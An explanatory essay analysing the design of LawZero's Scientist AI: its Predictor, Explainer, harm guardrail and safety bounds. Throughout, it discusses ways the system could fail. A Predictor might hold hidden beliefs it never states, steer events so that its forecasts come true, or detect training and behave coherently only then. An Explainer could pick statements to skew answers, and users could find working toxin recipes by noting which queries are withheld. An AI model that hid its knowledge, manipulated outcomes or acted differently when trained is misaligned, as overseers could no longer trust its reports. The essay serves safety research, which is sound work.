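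Designers' wording can determine whether a statement qualifies as a fact. If someone has tampered with a gauge, "the gauge read 11.4 bar" is true but "the pressure was 11.4 bar" may be false, so only the first belongs in the dataset as a fact. LawZero's own examples leave the boundary between facts and communication acts unclear. Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although no instrument measures that directly.

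Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. If a language model does the contextualization, it acts as an encoder, and the rest of the system never receives what it leaves out. An image network's output, such as "vapour near the valve", should probably also be recorded as a communication act, with the network as its source. The system could then learn how often that network is wrong.

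The second component is the Predictor, $Q$, a neural network that takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a probability. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is the contextualized dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours models with short descriptions. The Predictor starts from random weights, because a pretrained language model would already have learned from text that nobody had contextualized.

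The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can use the Explainer, a learned proposal network that suggests statements relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates whether each suggested statement is true, and the system averages the resulting answers:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is one sample of statements generated by the Explainer, with truth values drawn from the Predictor's probabilities. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, the Explainer might generate a proof sketch, and the Predictor may be able to estimate the probability of each step more reliably than that of the conjecture. The system can also show people the statements it used.

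When a record reports a claim, a rule requires the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among its suggestions. To explain why the investigator wrote "pump fault", the system has to estimate whether the pump had a fault. Without this rule, the Predictor would get little training in judging facts in areas where nearly all the data consist of what people said.

Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release the answer. The designers name a harmful event $H$, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer $q$ and if it withholds it. The system releases $q$ only if

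$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release }q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})<\alpha$$

where $c$ is the context, logit means log odds, and $\alpha$ is a threshold the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference in log odds would be about 3.7.

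### The evaluator is a neural network too

The 2025 version of the design, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides the work differently. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions. This division lets developers train the inference machine partly on cases sampled from the world model, as Le and colleagues trained their proposal networks. Developers can also compare the inference machine's answers with the theories.

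The 2026 version has no separate store of theories to compare the answers with. The posterior $P_n$ is a mathematical target that no computer could calculate exactly, and the Predictor's weights contain the system's approximation of it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the causal model as implicit in the estimator (their name for the Predictor) until the Explainer extracts parts of it. In Oh's terms, this world model is implicit, even though the system will state a belief about any sentence.

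In the plant monitor, hidden beliefs arose in the networks around the explicit model. In Scientist AI, the evaluator, called the Predictor, can have them too. Its inner layers might track the open cabinet door while it answers "2%" when asked about tampering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments do not rule out knowledge in the hidden layers that the Predictor's answers never reveal.

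Fornasiere and colleagues expect the explanations to act as an information bottleneck, with predictions passing through a causal model that people can read. But an immediate answer bypasses the explanation. Even in the averaged answer, the last step, $Q(y\mid x,z_k)$, receives the whole context $x$ as well as the suggested statements $z_k$. Anything the network detects in $x$ can therefore affect the result without appearing in the explanation.

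The Explainer may also arrange its statements in a chain or a graph. If each step received only the statements before it, and the last step did not receive $x$, the statements would be a real bottleneck. Designers would then have to check for leakage, because two networks trained together can give ordinary sentences extra meanings.

### Can the Predictor repair what the Explainer leaves out?

With importance sampling, a cause that the proposal network never draws gets a probability of zero. Omissions do less damage in Scientist AI, because the system accounts for both the truth and the falsity of a suggested statement. By the law of total probability, a perfectly coherent Predictor would give the same answer on average whatever the Explainer suggested. A real Predictor will not be perfectly coherent, so the Explainer's choice matters.

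Suppose the operator asks whether someone tampered with the sensor, and the Predictor gives these invented answers:

| Suggested statement | Chance that it is true | Tampering if true | Tampering if false | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (immediate answer) | | | | 2% |
| "The pump bearing is worn" | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| "The cabinet door was open" | 90% | 60% | 1% | 54% |

This Predictor can already express all its information about the door in words, but only when queried about it. When the Explainer proposes the bearing, the averaged answer matches the immediate one, so the comparison reveals no problem. When it proposes the door, the two answers differ by 52 percentage points. Training penalises such inconsistencies, so if the door came up often enough during training, the immediate answer should rise too, and the system would no longer depend on the Explainer for this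 question.

Judging proposals can therefore fix an omission only after something has proposed the missing statement. Under the rule about claims, the Explainer has to raise tampering if someone mentions it in a shift log, but the rule doesn't help with the door if nobody ever wrote about doors.

An Explainer with an aim could also exploit the incoherence by suggesting statements that move the average in its favour. Prover-estimator debate trains the estimator against this kind of selection. Bengio and colleagues rely on a more general penalty. They argue that a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must violate some consistency constraint among the stated probabilities, and that the training objective penalises the violation. This holds if the objective is perfect and applied to every query, but training can check only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of statements.

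### Whether the words keep their meaning

A probability for "someone tampered with the sensor" is useful only if the Predictor uses those words as people do. Predicting the data accurately does not guarantee this, because the truth of most claims never appears in the dataset.

LawZero's answer is semantic anchoring. The words that name a latent fact also appear inside communication acts, in paraphrases and translations, and in statements that imply or contradict that fact. A single shared meaning is the most compact explanation of all these records. If the Predictor gave "tampering" a private meaning, it would need additional structure to explain the word's ordinary use everywhere else, and a prior that favours short descriptions would make that less probable.

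This is a good argument against arbitrary meanings, such as swapping "tampering" with "pump fault". It is weaker against "what investigators would conclude", a meaning that is nearly right and fits most of the same records. Suppose again that investigators recognise 30 of 50 cases of tampering. If the other 20 left traces in the measurements, such as readings that disagree with a second gauge, then real tampering explains more of the data than the investigators' conclusions. If they left no trace in any record, both meanings fit equally well and only the prior can favour one over the other.

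Disagreement between people also helps rule out wrong meanings. Two investigators can write opposite conclusions, and it is then true that each wrote theirs, but the sensor was either tampered with or not. A Predictor that took "tampering" to mean "an investigator says so" would contradict itself in such cases. It could still take it to mean "what the best investigators would say", which remains consistent as long as those investigators agree.

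Semantic anchoring is at least the right kind of reply to Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because it is an argument that training would favor an honest system over a simulator. Its main premises are that latent facts will dominate the best explanations of the data, and that the Predictor will learn the meanings of statements well enough to apply them in new areas. But Bengio and colleagues present both premises as assumptions that developers should test.

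In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), an audience member asks which part of the plan is likely to be hardest. Bengio points to the possibility that the meanings of latent variables drift, which he has arguments against but cannot completely rule out. He suggests testing whether the Predictor's meanings match those of a normal language model. This test should catch private meanings, but a language model learns from what people write, so the test may not distinguish the truth from what experts would say.

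Bengio and colleagues state that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". The Explainer can only suggest statements, and the Predictor's internal representations might contain beliefs that no statement expresses. For example, the network might recognise a vibration pattern that precedes a bearing failure but that engineers have no name for. The Predictor can still use this pattern when someone asks whether the bearing will fail this week, so the lack of a name may matter less than it seems to. A hidden belief is more serious when it has important consequences that nobody has thought to ask about.

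Some knowledge may also be lost when it has to be put into a form people can read, as happened in Huang and colleagues' decoder. But sentences are much more flexible than that decoder's fixed set of concepts, so its result is weak evidence of how large the loss would be in Scientist AI.

### Withholding and lying

Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier with three outputs: true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the worst it can do is output "unknown" for something it could have deduced, and that people can trust its confident answers.

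Bengio and colleagues formalise this as epistemic caution. At level $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a query if

$$Q<\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P_n>\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P_n<1-\rho$$

With $\rho=10\%$, an answer below 5% is a failure if the posterior is above 10%. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every $\rho$, the share of failures among the queries the system will receive shrinks to zero as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all of those queries.

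The definition allows large errors. An answer fails at some level only if the posterior probability of the statement, or of its negation, is more than twice the Predictor's. A Predictor that answers 30% when the posterior is 60% therefore passes at every level. The convergence assumption would eventually rule out this error, but a developer who tested only for epistemic caution would not notice it.

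The guarantee also allows confident errors on rare queries, and it compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with the truth. If the dataset contains no evidence that a relief valve sticks in frost, a confident prediction that the valve will open can satisfy epistemic caution and still be wrong.

Bengio's safety argument is that people should not take an action if the system is unsure whether the action is harmful. But when a harm is rare, ignorance about it produces a low probability of harm instead of an "unknown". Suppose one alarm in 10,000 ends in an explosion. A Predictor that does not use anything it has detected about the current alarm will output a 0.01% probability of an explosion, and the three-way classifier will label the claim that this alarm will end in an explosion "false".

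Bengio's sensible remedy is to ask about the posterior itself. Given the prior and the dataset, "The posterior probability of an explosion is below 0.1%" is either true or false, although determining which may take more computing power than the system has. The Predictor can be uncertain about that statement, and the system can block the action unless the Predictor gives the statement a high probability. Bengio and colleagues use intervals like "below 0.1%" for threshold decisions, with a margin for the Predictor's error. The guardrail formula uses single estimates, so designers would have to include the margin in $\alpha$.

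Even a correct "unknown" is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the operator asks whether the relief valve will open tonight, and the system withholds its answer while the pressure rises. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative choice, and that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. At the plant, the designers would have to specify a fallback, such as reducing the pressure whenever the system gives no prediction.

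Withholding an answer can also reveal information. If the system gives low probabilities for toxin recipes that would fail and "noprediction" for ones that might work, a patient user can find the promising recipes by elimination. The guardrail compares releasing each answer with withholding it, so it doesn't count harm that withholding causes.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor can become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil and forecasting the World Cup. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then make sure of it by playing badly. A Predictor could learn similar behavior if training rewarded it when its released forecasts came true.

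Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward it, or choose which version to keep, on the basis of what its released answers cause. It can still learn to predict those consequences, because the design treats a released answer as an intervention and asks what would happen if the answer were $q$. When a forecast affects its own subject, as a published price forecast affects a market, the deployment code looks for an answer that remains correct after its release:

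$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{do(release } q)\big)$$

If several answers qualify, the code chooses among them by written rules that people can audit.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of consequence invariance. If future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the relabelled events exactly as it treated the originals. They prove that the posterior has this property, and they require the training process to respect the same symmetry.

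In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast affects which way it moves. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor therefore cannot use its forecasts to drive the number to +5 from both sides, because the symmetry would require it to drive the number to −5 as well. It could still drive the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the protection is incomplete. They also concede that their requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

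At the plant, consequence-invariance would rule out rewarding the monitor for closing incidents quickly. Staff might still write "pump fault" because the monitor had suggested it, and that record could enter the dataset for a later version. Contextualization reduces the damage, since the record would be treated as a claim made after the monitor's message. The rule against selecting future versions by their results in deployment depends more on the developer's discipline, especially if customers prefer one version to another.

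Another member of the audience at Bengio's talk asked whether a system that predicts what agents would do is already capable of agency. Bengio agreed that people could build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal. But he said that they would be choosing to do so, and that questions about facts do not create this kind of agency. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a public version of the system accept only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents would behave.

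### How rare a dangerous Predictor would be

Even with a neutral training target, the Predictor will be imperfect, and its errors might combine to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log odds of the harmful event $H$ by more than a chosen limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior $P_n$ gives the probability of $H$ in each case.

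They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures their overall disagreement with the posterior. The safety bound uses two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers set the network's weights at random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

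If $\nu_t$ is the distribution of Predictors after $t$ steps of training, then

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The theorem holds because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, and the average over all bands can't be higher than that. For example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance that training had produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step would be at most one in a million. But nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice, so the theorem's value depends on the arguments that they are small.

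The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, one Predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. They offer this as an illustration and say the theorem does not assume independence.

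Real errors are unlikely to be close to independent, because the same weights produce every answer. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a band have a feature that makes them classify slow manipulation as friendly conversation. That feature could cause all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share would be about 1%, however many messages the harm required. KataGo had a flaw of this kind in how it evaluated rings of stones.

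An appendix to the July paper breaks the bound for a single loss band $B$ into parts:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\le\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\log N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big]$$

Here $d_B$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi_B$ measures how unusual a dangerous pattern is among them. Their product makes the bound small, while the other terms make it larger. Of these, $N_H(B)$ counts the patterns that could cause the harm, $K_B^{\mu}$ allows for random initialisation favouring them, and $K_B(t)$ allows for training favouring them.

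Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protective term can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which many Predictors have nearly the same loss. A feature that affects thousands of rare conversations could be such a direction, since errors on rare queries add little to the average loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety queries a minimum weight, which should help, but the critical messages might still be a small part of those queries.

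The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring harm. The dangerous share could increase only through an accidental link between danger and something training does favour. Such links seem quite possible, because networks often learn shortcuts for their simplicity, and "polite messages are harmless" is a simple rule that works most of the time. Training could make this shortcut more common without rewarding any harm it causes.

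$R_{\text{shell}}$ is also difficult to estimate. A randomly initialised network will practically never have a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers can't collect examples from the bands that matter most by initialising many networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics and searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

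The main claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Support from Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within their model |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists |
| Training produces epistemic caution | Proved, if answers converge to the posterior |
| Answers converge to the posterior on nearly all queries | Assumed |
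| Words keep their intended meanings | Argued informally |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small | Argued, with a geometric model |
| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

The last assumption is needed because the effects of individually acceptable answers can add up. If each of 50 answers raised the log odds of harm by 0.1, together they could multiply the odds by about 148. With $\alpha=0.2$, the guardrail would release all 50. Designers can set a limit for the whole series, but they still have to show that the limits on single answers keep the total below it.

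The most important detail for hidden beliefs is that the bound compares the system with one that never answers. If the Predictor detects tampering and the system withholds the answer, the operator is no worse off than with a silent system, so the resulting accident does not count as harm that the Predictor added. A reassuring answer of "2%" would count if it made an accident more likely than silence. As Bengio and colleagues say, the bound can therefore hold without a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but it does not guarantee that the Predictor's knowledge will reach the operator.

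### Experiments so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the July paper, states that the safety case rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee. The paper proposes asking about the same claim in factual form and as a communication act, then checking that the answers differ where they should. It also proposes testing whether answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether the Predictor handles contradictions correctly. Finally, it suggests retraining an existing language model on contextualized data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of the original.

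LawZero's *Research* page, which is incomplete and omits the July paper, lists one experimental study, also from 2026. That study does not test the Scientist AI design. The researchers disturbed the activations of existing language models while the models processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. In some trials they switched off part of the activations, a technique called dropout that developers use in training. In others they added random noise. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters easily found the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

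The researchers discuss whether a model could use such disturbances to detect that it is in training. This matters for Scientist AI because its safety case relies on training to penalise incoherent answers. A Predictor that could detect training might give coherent answers only during training. The experiment shows that models can detect the disturbances, but it does not show that they behave differently because of them.

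Researchers could test for hidden beliefs more directly without a full-sized system. They could train a small Predictor on contextualized records from a simulated plant, where the true cause of every alarm is known. Conditional probing, with the Predictor's stated probabilities as the baseline, would estimate how much more information about tampering its inner layers contain than its answers do. Researchers could repeat the test after more training to see whether the gap closes as the Predictor approaches the posterior.
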